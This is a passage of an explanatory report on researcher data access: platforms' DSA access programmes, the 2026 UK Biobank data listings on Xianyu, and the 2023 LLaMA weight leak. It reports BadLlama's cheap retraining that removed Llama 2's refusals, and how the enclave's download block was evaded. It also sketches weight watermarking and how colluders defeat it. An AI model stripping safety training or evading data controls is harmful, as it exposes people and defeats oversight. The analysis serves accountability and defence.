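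For large-scale analysis, researchers use the library's interface inside a secure enclave, which they enter by installing special network software, verifying their identity more than once and logging in to a virtual computer. They can retrieve up to 100,000 records at a time. They may download Facebook posts only from pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and from profiles with at least 25,000 followers. They analyse other posts inside the enclave and export their results. They can publish their findings but cannot share the full set of posts behind them, so another team that doubts a finding must apply for its own access.

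Some of this protection has an obvious purpose, since a stalker or a data broker could use a complete, searchable copy of posts by people with small followings, even if each post was public. The enclave's purpose is less clear when the posts come from politicians. The follower thresholds also work badly in smaller countries. A major page in a small European country may have fewer than 15,000 followers, and researchers there told Mimizuka and colleagues that Meta had set the threshold by American standards. One European political scientist called the tool "barely usable" and doubted that anyone was really using it.

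### What applicants for public data found

Meta's library also serves a legal purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these services' data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts and their like counts, while Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as records of which posts users reported. Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

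The routes differ most in who approves applicants, which is the platform itself for public data and a public authority for non-public data. The conditions for public data are also somewhat lighter. *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, explains that applicants for public data need not work for a research organisation but must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it.

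Mimizuka and colleagues studied how the platforms' programmes worked in practice. They ran a survey for about three months through professional associations and research networks, and received 180 responses. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 19 researchers, of whom 14 worked at universities and 12 were based in the EU. The survey asked what had happened to people's applications:

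| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No decision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| CrowdTangle | 21 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

With the smaller programmes included, 116 applications had produced 30 acceptances and 22 refusals, so more than half were still pending. These figures are not representative, because the sample was small and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. TikTok says it has given access to almost 1,000 research teams, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. Some interviewees had TikTok access, so the zero in the table understates how often the company granted it.

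One interviewee, a computer scientist who wanted to study hate speech on X, exchanged several emails with the company, which then told her that her question was outside the scope of the DSA. She disagreed but had no way to appeal. Another interviewee, a researcher at a European civil-society group, had to answer about 40 questions for LinkedIn. TikTok turned him down because he did not work at a university, although the DSA does not limit access to universities.

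Researchers who did get access found problems with the data. One asked TikTok's interface for a politician's videos from a single month and received ten, then ran the same query again and received nine. The politician's profile showed twelve. He could catch the error because the videos were public and he could count them, a check that users of the Facebook links dataset could not make.

Some researchers changed what they studied. One gave TikTok a lower priority because he and his colleagues did not believe they could answer their question with its data. Others scraped websites, which usually breaks the platform's terms, or bought data from commercial vendors. Several interviewees did not consider the loss of access total, saying that the field had studied Twitter too much because its data was easy to get, and had treated it as a stand-in for the whole internet.

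Platforms' application forms ask for a specific research question, which is a reasonable request from a data holder. But when the platform is also the subject of the research, it learns in advance what the researcher hopes to find. A platform that wanted to avoid an unwelcome study would know which application to refuse, and the applicant could not tell that refusal from an ordinary one. Mimizuka and colleagues report this as a particular concern among their interviewees but do not document a case of it.

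### Vetted researchers and non-public data

Article 40(4) takes the decision away from the platform. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that supervises online services, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides who counts as a vetted researcher. For most of the large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40(8) sets seven conditions. Applicants must show that they:

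- belong to a research organisation;
- are independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the project;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they ask for, over the period they ask for;
- will use it to study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures platforms take against them;
- will publish their results free of charge.

Researchers can be based anywhere in the world. They apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or directly to the one that will decide. Coimisiún na Meán expects many applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply first to the coordinator in their own country. That coordinator gives only an opinion. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to reach a decision, and if it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the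 data.

The platform cannot refuse outright. It has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. A law firm's guide on Mondaq lists the later stages: possible mediation, a data access agreement, and monitoring, with the possibility that the researcher loses access at any time. Platforms may also suggest how researchers should view the data, for example in an enclave, but the detailed rules published on EUR-Lex do not require the coordinator to accept the suggestion.

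Applicants have to describe and justify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called these underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 lecture (summarised in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). A team comparing several platforms must apply separately for each.

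### The first year

Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The three, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator refused their application on 19 February 2026, on five of the seven conditions.

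Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what went wrong with their application. They had not shown sufficiently that they were independent of commercial interests, that they could keep the data secure, that they needed all of it, or how they would publish without exposing anyone. They had also not proved that they were eligible researchers, despite working full time at universities, because they had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and they now think of it as a legal case that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

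Their list of failures does not include two of the conditions, disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research. The regulator apparently did not object to their stated purpose, but it wanted evidence for everything else. This is nearly the opposite of how Facebook treated app developers in 2014.

By 19 May 2026 coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, that they had approved none, so no researcher had yet obtained non-public data through it. There is no published refusal rate, and some applicants were still revising their proposals with the coordinators, so the procedure may be slow rather than impossible.

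Enforcement has moved faster on public data. The Commission polices the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using misleading "verified" badges and keeping a poor advertising archive. AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures to request public data. Meta disputed that it had broken the law. In November 2026 it settled a related case about how users report illegal content and appeal against decisions, but the findings on researcher access remain unresolved, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*.

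The act now also covers an AI service. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for AI systems. In principle, a vetted researcher could therefore request non-public data about ChatGPT's effects on elections, for example.

### Was privacy a pretext?

An American information scientist told Mimizuka and colleagues that platforms could "weaponize" the language of privacy to share as little as possible. Platforms respond that regulators now criticise their caution after punishing them for being trusting. TikTok told RTÉ that easing its data safeguards would put the DSA in "direct tension" with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Outsiders can check whether a company's restrictions are tightest where the privacy risk is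 greatest, even though they cannot know its motives.

The delay at Social Science One fits the platforms' account quite well. The ICO had fined Facebook over Kogan's app in October 2018, and the FTC imposed a much larger penalty midway through the delay. A detailed table of who had clicked on what could have exposed people, and Facebook added noise to guard against that. The law was also unclear. The EU's data protection authorities did not adopt the final version of EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) until September 2026, about three years after the largest platforms had to begin complying with the DSA.

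Regulators have also been strict. The Irish authority refused Goanta and Iamnitchi partly over security and confidentiality, even though a study of TikTok posed no threat to its own reputation. Heavy demands on researchers are therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

The platforms' privacy explanation fits the Ad Observatory case poorly, because Facebook cited a legal order that did not require its actions. Privacy also makes it hard to explain why platforms restrict researchers' access to prominent public accounts, since anyone can read a minister's posts. A price of $5,000 a month excludes doctoral students but not marketing firms, and it makes no user safer. Weller noted that the platforms that called researchers too negligent to trust with sensitive data regularly sell such data to customers. Burnat and Davidson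 rated commercial partners' access as "extensive" at all four platforms they examined closely.

However, platforms may have set these prices more to make money than to avoid scrutiny. Mimizuka and colleagues point out that posts became valuable for training language models, which gave platforms a reason to stop giving them away to anyone. Platforms may have shut out researchers who cannot afford the fee without intending to.

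Privacy was a real reason for caution with non-public data and the links dataset. It explains little of the caution over public posts by well-known accounts, and the legal reason Facebook gave in the NYU case was wrong.

The conflict of interest would remain even if every platform acted in good faith. Mimizuka and colleagues borrow the phrase "independence by permission" from Wagner, who used it to describe Meta's joint research with academics on the 2020 US election. Researchers may be free to write what they like but still need the company's permission to study it. The same problem arises in AI when OpenAI controls what its outside assessors can see. A regulator deciding on access would not share the company's motive to block embarrassing studies, but it would need enough staff to approve good ones.

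In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to set default time limits for American teenagers and restrict their late-night use. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to establish independently whether such measures work. Meta has the data to find out, but a British taskforce, for which she was the lead author, reported in September that outside researchers still face significant barriers to getting it.

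## UK Biobank data offered for sale in 2026

UK Biobank, a British medical charity, has shared its data far more freely than the social media platforms. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers, who answered questions about their health and lives, gave biological samples and let the charity follow their medical records. They agreed that academic and commercial researchers anywhere in the world could use the data for health research in the public interest. The charity removes names, addresses and NHS numbers before sharing the data.

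On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report in June. The committee cautioned that it had relied heavily on accounts from the institutions involved and could verify little of them.

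### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download the data. Applicants had to belong to a recognised research organisation and propose health research in the public interest. Their institution signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. Institutions reported to UK Biobank every year, and its staff compared each project's publications with the approved application.

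UK Biobank describes its approach in terms of the Five Safes. It counted the contract's security requirements as "safe settings" and its review of publications as "safe outputs". The campaign group medConfidential, which monitors the use of patients' data, objects in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, pointing out that the definitions UK Biobank links to require a secure laboratory and the screening of whatever leaves it. A review of publications can catch a table in a journal article that carelessly discloses data, but it won't catch someone selling a file, because the seller won't submit the file for publication.

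UK Biobank began moving away from downloads because it was about to have the whole genomes of all its participants, which was too much data for researchers to download. In 2020, with £20 million from the Wellcome foundation, it began building the Research Analysis Platform, where researchers could work on the data in the cloud. The platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021, but for almost three years they could still download everything except the genome sequences.

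In May 2024 UK Biobank decided on "platform by default". By the end of August, engineers had marked its data files as non-downloadable in thousands of existing workspaces. Researchers could still download their own results, which they needed for publication, but nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records.

UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until it had an output check. A consultancy began drafting a specification that March, and UK Biobank started looking for suppliers in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light. Meanwhile, thousands of projects kept using other health data on the platform without a check.

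### How a secure enclave works

Only people named as collaborators on an approved application could register for UK Biobank's platform, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by DNAnexus, the American company that runs the platform. In *Accessing the Research Analysis Platform*, DNAnexus explains that users linked their platform account to a separate UK Biobank account, and that some organisations used their own single sign-on system. UK Biobank later added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This stops a stranger with a stolen password, but an account holder can still let a colleague in by reading out the code.

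After logging in, the researcher opens a workspace that contains the project's data and the software to analyse it. The analysis runs on the platform's computers, so the researcher needs to download only the results.

The platform then blocks downloads of the original data. On UK Biobank's platform, this block depended on a mark attached to each file the charity supplied. If a user opened a table of diagnoses, deleted one column and saved the rest as a new file, the platform would treat that file as the user's own work and allow its download, even though it still described half a million people. UK Biobank believes the sellers did something like this, modifying participants' records and then exporting them. Its rules and compulsory training forbade this, but the platform had no technical control to prevent it.

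In a fully closed enclave, a checker then examines the output for rows that describe individual people and totals that cover too few people. UK Biobank already gave researchers similar guidance for publications, such as never reporting a number below five, but left them to apply it themselves.

An enclave without an output check prevents accidental downloads of the original files, and the genome sequences are too large to smuggle out easily. However, a table with half a million rows and a hundred short columns takes up only a few hundred megabytes, so anyone willing to break the rules could take one.

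Finally, the enclave records what each account does. DNAnexus monitored the platform and alerted UK Biobank to suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it had happened. UK Biobank learned of the sales from the anonymous email. It later obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and warned that they might be incomplete.

### Manual and automated checking

UK Biobank estimated that checking outgoing files manually would take more than 80 full-time staff because so many researchers used the platform. It therefore planned an automated system in which an airlock would hold each file and a "decision engine" would use AI to assess it, leaving fewer files for people to review. The airlock was due in October or November 2026 and the decision engine between April and June 2027, although the committee's summary gives early 2027 for the whole system.

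Human checkers can ask a researcher to explain a strange file and judge whether it makes sense for the project, but they are slow and may disagree about the same table. An automated system applies the same tests to every file and can keep up with thousands of users, but someone smuggling data out can adapt after learning what the tests detect, for instance by spreading a table across many innocent-looking files. Using software for routine cases and people for doubtful ones is a sensible compromise, provided the software can identify the doubtful ones.

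AI models are hard for either kind of checker to assess. The committee warned that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A person inspecting the model's weights would see only numbers. The checker would have to test what the model can reproduce, or refuse to release models trained on individual records.

The committee concluded that the April incident "should no longer be possible" once an output check is in place. That conclusion is reasonable for the export of whole tables. Someone could still smuggle out small pieces, but would need much longer to assemble data worth buying.

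### The three listings

UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers on Xianyu. Most offered summary statistics that were already public or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer participants' individual records.

The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and received screenshots, which its analysts traced to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

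A UK Biobank contractor obtained a sample from another listing. It contained a limited set of health outcomes, and analysts traced it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there similarly said that an unregistered temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

In both cases, as described, the login control failed first. UK Biobank had vetted the account holders, but it could not tell that someone else was using their accounts. The data then got out because there was no check on outputs. A closer look at the projects' stated purposes would not have helped, since nothing suggests that either project was a sham.

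The committee did not establish whether the account holders lent their logins or had them stolen. This matters for preventing a repeat because stronger authentication works against theft, while an institution that wants to stop lending has to give researchers a reason to refuse and a quick way to register a colleague who needs access.

Both explanations also came from people whose hospitals faced a ban. It is less embarrassing for a hospital to say that an unregistered person misused an account than to admit that an approved researcher sold the data. The explanations may well be true, but UK Biobank could not verify them. It banned both hospitals anyway and began closing their other projects.

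The remaining listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements and included a screenshot of pseudonymous identifiers, the codes that stand in for participants' names. UK Biobank traced the identifiers to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The project's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and said it was not theirs. UK Biobank's analysts agreed, and found that it matched data supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how a listing for one project's data came to include another project's identifiers. UK Biobank banned the first two hospitals but may reconsider when its investigation ends. The missing output check probably contributed here too, since UK Biobank believes that someone exported this data from the platform. No one knows whose account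 they used.

On 25 April a second anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis, of using UK Biobank records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the informant's sample to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University and asked the university to explain.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from the three listings. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that the vendor did not think anyone had bought the data before the listings came down. However, a sale could have happened without the marketplace knowing, because Xianyu carries only advertisements and sellers deliver the goods elsewhere, for example through cloud storage. At least two datasets did reach other people, since UK Biobank's contractor obtained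 one and the lead researcher in Beijing obtained another.

An independent risk expert advising the committee noted that UK Biobank might never have found out about the listings without the tip-off. The charity was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, but the company missed every listing, even though they mentioned UK Biobank and were on a public website.

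### Copies that nobody can account for

The platform could protect only the data held on it, but between 2012 and 2024 UK Biobank had allowed thousands of projects to keep their own copies. The project behind the first listing had one, so an output check would not have secured all the data in that hospital.

| What the committee counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Projects that downloaded data, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
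| Projects still holding downloads in mid-2024 | 3,000 |
| Projects still holding downloads in April 2026, all due to end by April 2027 | 1,200 |
| Institutions allowed to download data before August 2024 | 1,500 |
| Institutions whose contracts had expired without confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Institutions with an exemption from the 2024 download ban | 200 |

The exemptions began after researchers working on medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Most run until the end of 2026. The committee also thought some institutions might have downloaded data from the platform against the rules, but it gave no number.

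medConfidential concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers "never confirm deletion". It apparently compared the 700 institutions with the 1,500, which gives 47%. The committee did not say whether the larger group includes the smaller one. If the groups are separate, the share is 700 out of 2,200, or 32%. If the 700 are among the 1,500, the share of institutions that have missed the deadline is probably above 47%, because some of the others are still entitled to their data. medConfidential also writes that UK Biobank has around 7,000 projects. The committee's figure of more than 4,000 is not directly comparable, because it leaves out projects that worked only on the platform.

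An institution may have deleted the data without confirming it, since researchers move on and forget paperwork. A confirmation does not prove deletion either, as Facebook found with its deletion certificates. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it do so where the risk was greatest.

Researchers had also been publishing participants' records by accident. Journals commonly require authors to share their analysis code, and some authors uploaded the data along with it to GitHub, a public website for code, where anyone could copy it. medConfidential puts the number of exposures at more than 500 and says UK Biobank has admitted them. In March 2026, before the listings appeared, medConfidential's *Consolidated biobank questions* (2026) argued that UK Biobank had no effective way even to contact the researchers responsible.

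Even a partly closed enclave does a lot to prevent this kind of mistake. If the data stays on the platform, a researcher's code folder contains no participants' records, so uploading the whole folder doesn't expose any. The committee therefore wanted researchers to hold as few downloaded copies as possible, including legitimate ones.

### Could anyone recognise a participant?

UK Biobank says that, as far as it knows, nobody has identified a participant from its data without that person's cooperation. It mentions cooperation because *The Guardian* reported a case in which a participant took part in the attempt. If the journalists used only details from the volunteer that an employer or neighbour might know, an employer or neighbour could have found the record too, and other participants would have reason to worry.

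Very little information might be enough to identify a participant. Suppose the 500,000 participants were born at an even rate over 30 years, so that about 700 shared any particular sex and month and year of birth. Suppose also that one participant in 5,000 had an operation on a certain day. Someone who knew a participant's sex, month and year of birth, and operation date would expect only about 0.14 other people to match, so a single matching record would very probably be the right one. This works only if the file includes those details and the searcher knows that the person is in the study.

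UK Biobank tries to make such matches harder by withholding rare occupations, blurring faces in brain scans and normally giving locations only to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because someone who secretly identified a participant would have no reason to report it. The committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject and recommended outside research that takes new AI models into account.

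### The race-science dispute of 2024

UK Biobank had already faced a public argument over whether people it had never approved were using its data. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported, based at least partly on an undercover recording, that a far-right network had obtained some of it. The network included the Human Diversity Foundation, where Emil Kirkegaard and his team worked on what UK Biobank calls "race science". UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) defended the charity's vetting and promised that researchers would no longer download data.

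UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named and had blocked Kirkegaard's group because it did not consider them genuine researchers. A search of the internet and dark web had found nothing. The speakers in the recording mentioned a file type that UK Biobank does not use, so its analysts concluded that the speakers were probably discussing public summary statistics. Kirkegaard had also previously claimed to have the data while he was still applying for it. UK Biobank asked *The Guardian* for the full recording and transcript, but the newspaper refused.

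The file type is the charity's best evidence, and Kirkegaard's earlier claims are a good reason to doubt his word. The other points are weaker. An unapproved person can get data from someone with approval, as appears to have happened at the two Chinese hospitals, and a similar internet search in 2026 missed public advertisements. The evidence fits summary statistics better than stolen records, but UK Biobank could not rule out a leak because thousands of projects held copies outside its control.

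### Criticism of the review

medConfidential calls the Oversight Committee's work superficial. UK Biobank had promised participants a "comprehensive and forensic" investigation. Instead, the group objects, the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and spoke to no other staff. Its secretary was UK Biobank's own general counsel. According to medConfidential, it also ignored Yale University, which UK Biobank's chief executive had named to the BBC as another institution that broke the rules, and the terms of reference excluded the 500 or more earlier exposures.

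The last complaint is partly right. The terms direct the committee to "the recent Incident" and its direct and indirect causes, and do not explicitly exclude anything. The committee discussed accidental publication on GitHub and recommended a remedy, but did not say how often it had happened.

The committee's conclusions are easier to defend than its independence. Two of its five members came from outside the charity's board, one of them a former national security adviser, and the committee hired the independent risk expert. It finished within about six weeks and criticised UK Biobank for telling the full board only after a week, taking too long to contact participants and policing researchers too slowly. Its most important finding, that nobody checked what left the platform, does not depend on whom it interviewed.

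A longer review could have told participants how many other people had exported records in the same way. medConfidential notes that UK Biobank published the report without any analysis of how researchers had used the download function. The charity was still working through the logs, and until it completes that analysis, the three listings show only the people who were caught advertising the data.

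Outside experts had mixed views. One quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought that keeping the data on the platform would fix a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust". Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argued more broadly that approving researchers at the start is not enough and that institutions should remain accountable for what happens to the data later. Technical controls and accountability support each other here, because once a log has identified an account, only the researcher's institution can find out who was using it.

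### The cost of closing the platform

At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, just before the minister spoke in Parliament. It terminated analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen in early May. The committee later called that date unrealistic.

Researchers reported missed thesis deadlines, lost conference submissions and trouble with paid projects. UK Biobank covered their storage costs, and its *A message for researchers* promised to extend their projects and computing credits free of charge. An extension does not help a doctoral student whose funding has run out. People with applications under review would have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). The charity also stopped adding data, and its *When will there be any new data releases?*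 (2026) put the next release in the first half of 2027.

Nobody has published a total for the work lost in the closure, but a rough calculation allows a comparison with the staff time checking would have taken. If one in ten of the researchers relied on the platform, and each lost half their working time for seven months, they lost about 830 researcher-years in total. Eighty checkers working from August 2024 to April 2026 would have put in about 130 staff-years. The assumptions about researchers are guesses, and UK Biobank would have had to keep paying checkers indefinitely. Still, the charity would have paid for the checkers itself, while much of the loss from the closure fell on researchers and their funders.

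The closure also cut off the wrong researchers. Those who had moved to the platform lost access, while those with valid contracts for downloaded copies could keep using them. medConfidential accuses UK Biobank of creating "terrible incentives", and on this point it is right, because the closure gave researchers a practical reason to want a private copy. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

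The charity's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers would be able to analyse data but not download results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions for each researcher's return. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and the researcher's project and institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and data deletion. The last condition gives institutions a reason to answer old deletion requests, because one neglected project can keep their other researchers out.

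The September date slipped, and users were still asking for news in mid-September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. Caixin adds that the charity will more closely examine the identity, credentials and data-management ability of researchers and institutions, and will step up monitoring and penalties.

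Stricter identity checks would not by themselves have stopped the two hospital cases, since the registered account holders seem to have been genuine researchers. Checking how well an institution manages its data would address the problem more directly, because the hospitals had failed to keep unregistered people out of those accounts. On 26 November the University of Manchester invited its researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", including what they would be allowed to take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

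## Meta's LLaMA weights, given to approved researchers in 2023

Meta lost control of the copies researchers downloaded much faster than UK Biobank did. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. By 3 March anyone could download the weights.

The models had between 7 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on many tests. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, and that this had held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. OpenAI gave outsiders only structured access to GPT-3, so they could not examine its internals. Researchers with LLaMA's weights could examine that model's internals and also retrain it.

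### The application and the licence

Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, Meta emailed approved applicants a signed link, a web address containing a code that unlocks the download. *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, appears to repeat the form's wording, in which Meta promised to review each applicant's "use case" and to use their details only to assess eligibility.

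Academics, government bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. It did not explain in its announcement how staff would verify an applicant's affiliation or judge their purpose.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed recipients to use the software only for non-commercial research, and prohibited military and surveillance uses. Meta could end the licence at any time, and any breach ended it automatically. Unlike UK Biobank's contract, the licence did not require recipients to delete their copies, report on their work or submit to an audit. It also let them distribute copies for their own non-commercial research, provided they included the licence text.

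### The leak

On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to each other, so the original owner has no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's code page, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes as mockery of the application process.

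While waiting for the torrent to finish, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, looked through the files he had already downloaded. One contained the link Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. The four models together have about 118 billion parameters, or roughly 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the 220 megabytes a second that Presser got from Meta's server, downloading all four would take about 18 minutes.

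He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put all the files on another company's servers and changed his download script to fetch them from there.

On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, and GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, mostly copies of the original. This made the weights harder to find, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, had told The Verge that computing demands would be the main limit on using the largest model. Users soon partly overcame this limit. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one person ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre chip and another ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro.

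### What Meta, the researchers and the senators said

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

Researchers disagreed about the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on computer security, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting malicious use of language models for some time, but no cases had been documented. Biderman worried that companies that share a model in good faith and then see it leaked may not share the next one. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, because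 the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many people Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an interface or a sandbox instead of sharing the weights. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws. Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science to VentureBeat but declined to comment further.

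The senators' complaint about foreseeability is more convincing than their examples of harm. They reported that people had used the leaked model to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They described spam and cybercrime only as uses that were "easy to imagine".

### Why nobody can recall a copied model

A short calculation shows why the leak was predictable. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on or losing them to a thief. If these chances were independent, the probability that no copy leaked would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 100 recipients it would be about 90%. Outsiders do not know how many people Meta approved, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, because the vetting has to succeed with every one.

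After a leak, a developer has little chance of getting every copy deleted. If 1,000 strangers held a copy and Meta had a 99% chance of persuading each one to delete it, the chance that no copy survived would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A single surviving copy is enough to make more.

Meta also has no log of what people do with their copies, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that it cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model. Meta could revoke a recipient's licence, but the file would still work. If Meta found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a better version but could not make anyone install it.

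LLaMA had few safeguards. The senators reported that it would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. Training the model to refuse would not have helped for long. In *BadLlama* (2023), Ladish and three colleagues retrained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's next model, for less than $200. It mostly stopped refusing and kept its general abilities.

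### Could Meta have traced the leaker?

Soon after the leak, people speculated that Meta could trace it. Presser agreed, because each approved applicant seemed to have their own download link and the leaker had left theirs in the torrent. Meta would only have to check which applicant had received that link. There is no public record of Meta naming or suing anyone.

If matching the link worked, it was only because the leaker carelessly left it in. A mark inside the weights is harder to remove. The developer secretly picks some parameters and raises or lowers each one slightly, in a pattern that encodes the recipient's number. The changes are too small to affect the model's output. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from it and reads the pattern from the difference.

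A mark of 14 binary digits can distinguish 16,384 recipients. If the developer repeated each digit across a million parameters, the mark would occupy 14 million of the 7 billion parameters in the smallest LLaMA model, or 0.2%. A leaker could obscure each individual change by adding random noise to every parameter, but the developer could reduce that noise by a factor of 1,000 by averaging over the million parameters that carry each digit. Collusion is harder to defend against, because two recipients can compare their copies, see where they differ, and mix the two versions to confuse the trace. Some codes resist this, but they need longer marks.

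Meta probably did not mark the weights in this way. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched. If he compared the files exactly, and his official copy came through a different recipient, the match rules out individual marks.

Marking each researcher's copy could have raised the chance of catching a leaker. This could have deterred people with careers to lose, but only if Meta had told applicants about the marks beforehand. A mark would also have shown only whose copy leaked, so an honest researcher whose laptop was stolen would have looked the same as a dishonest one. Marking would not have affected copies already in circulation.

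### What people did with the models

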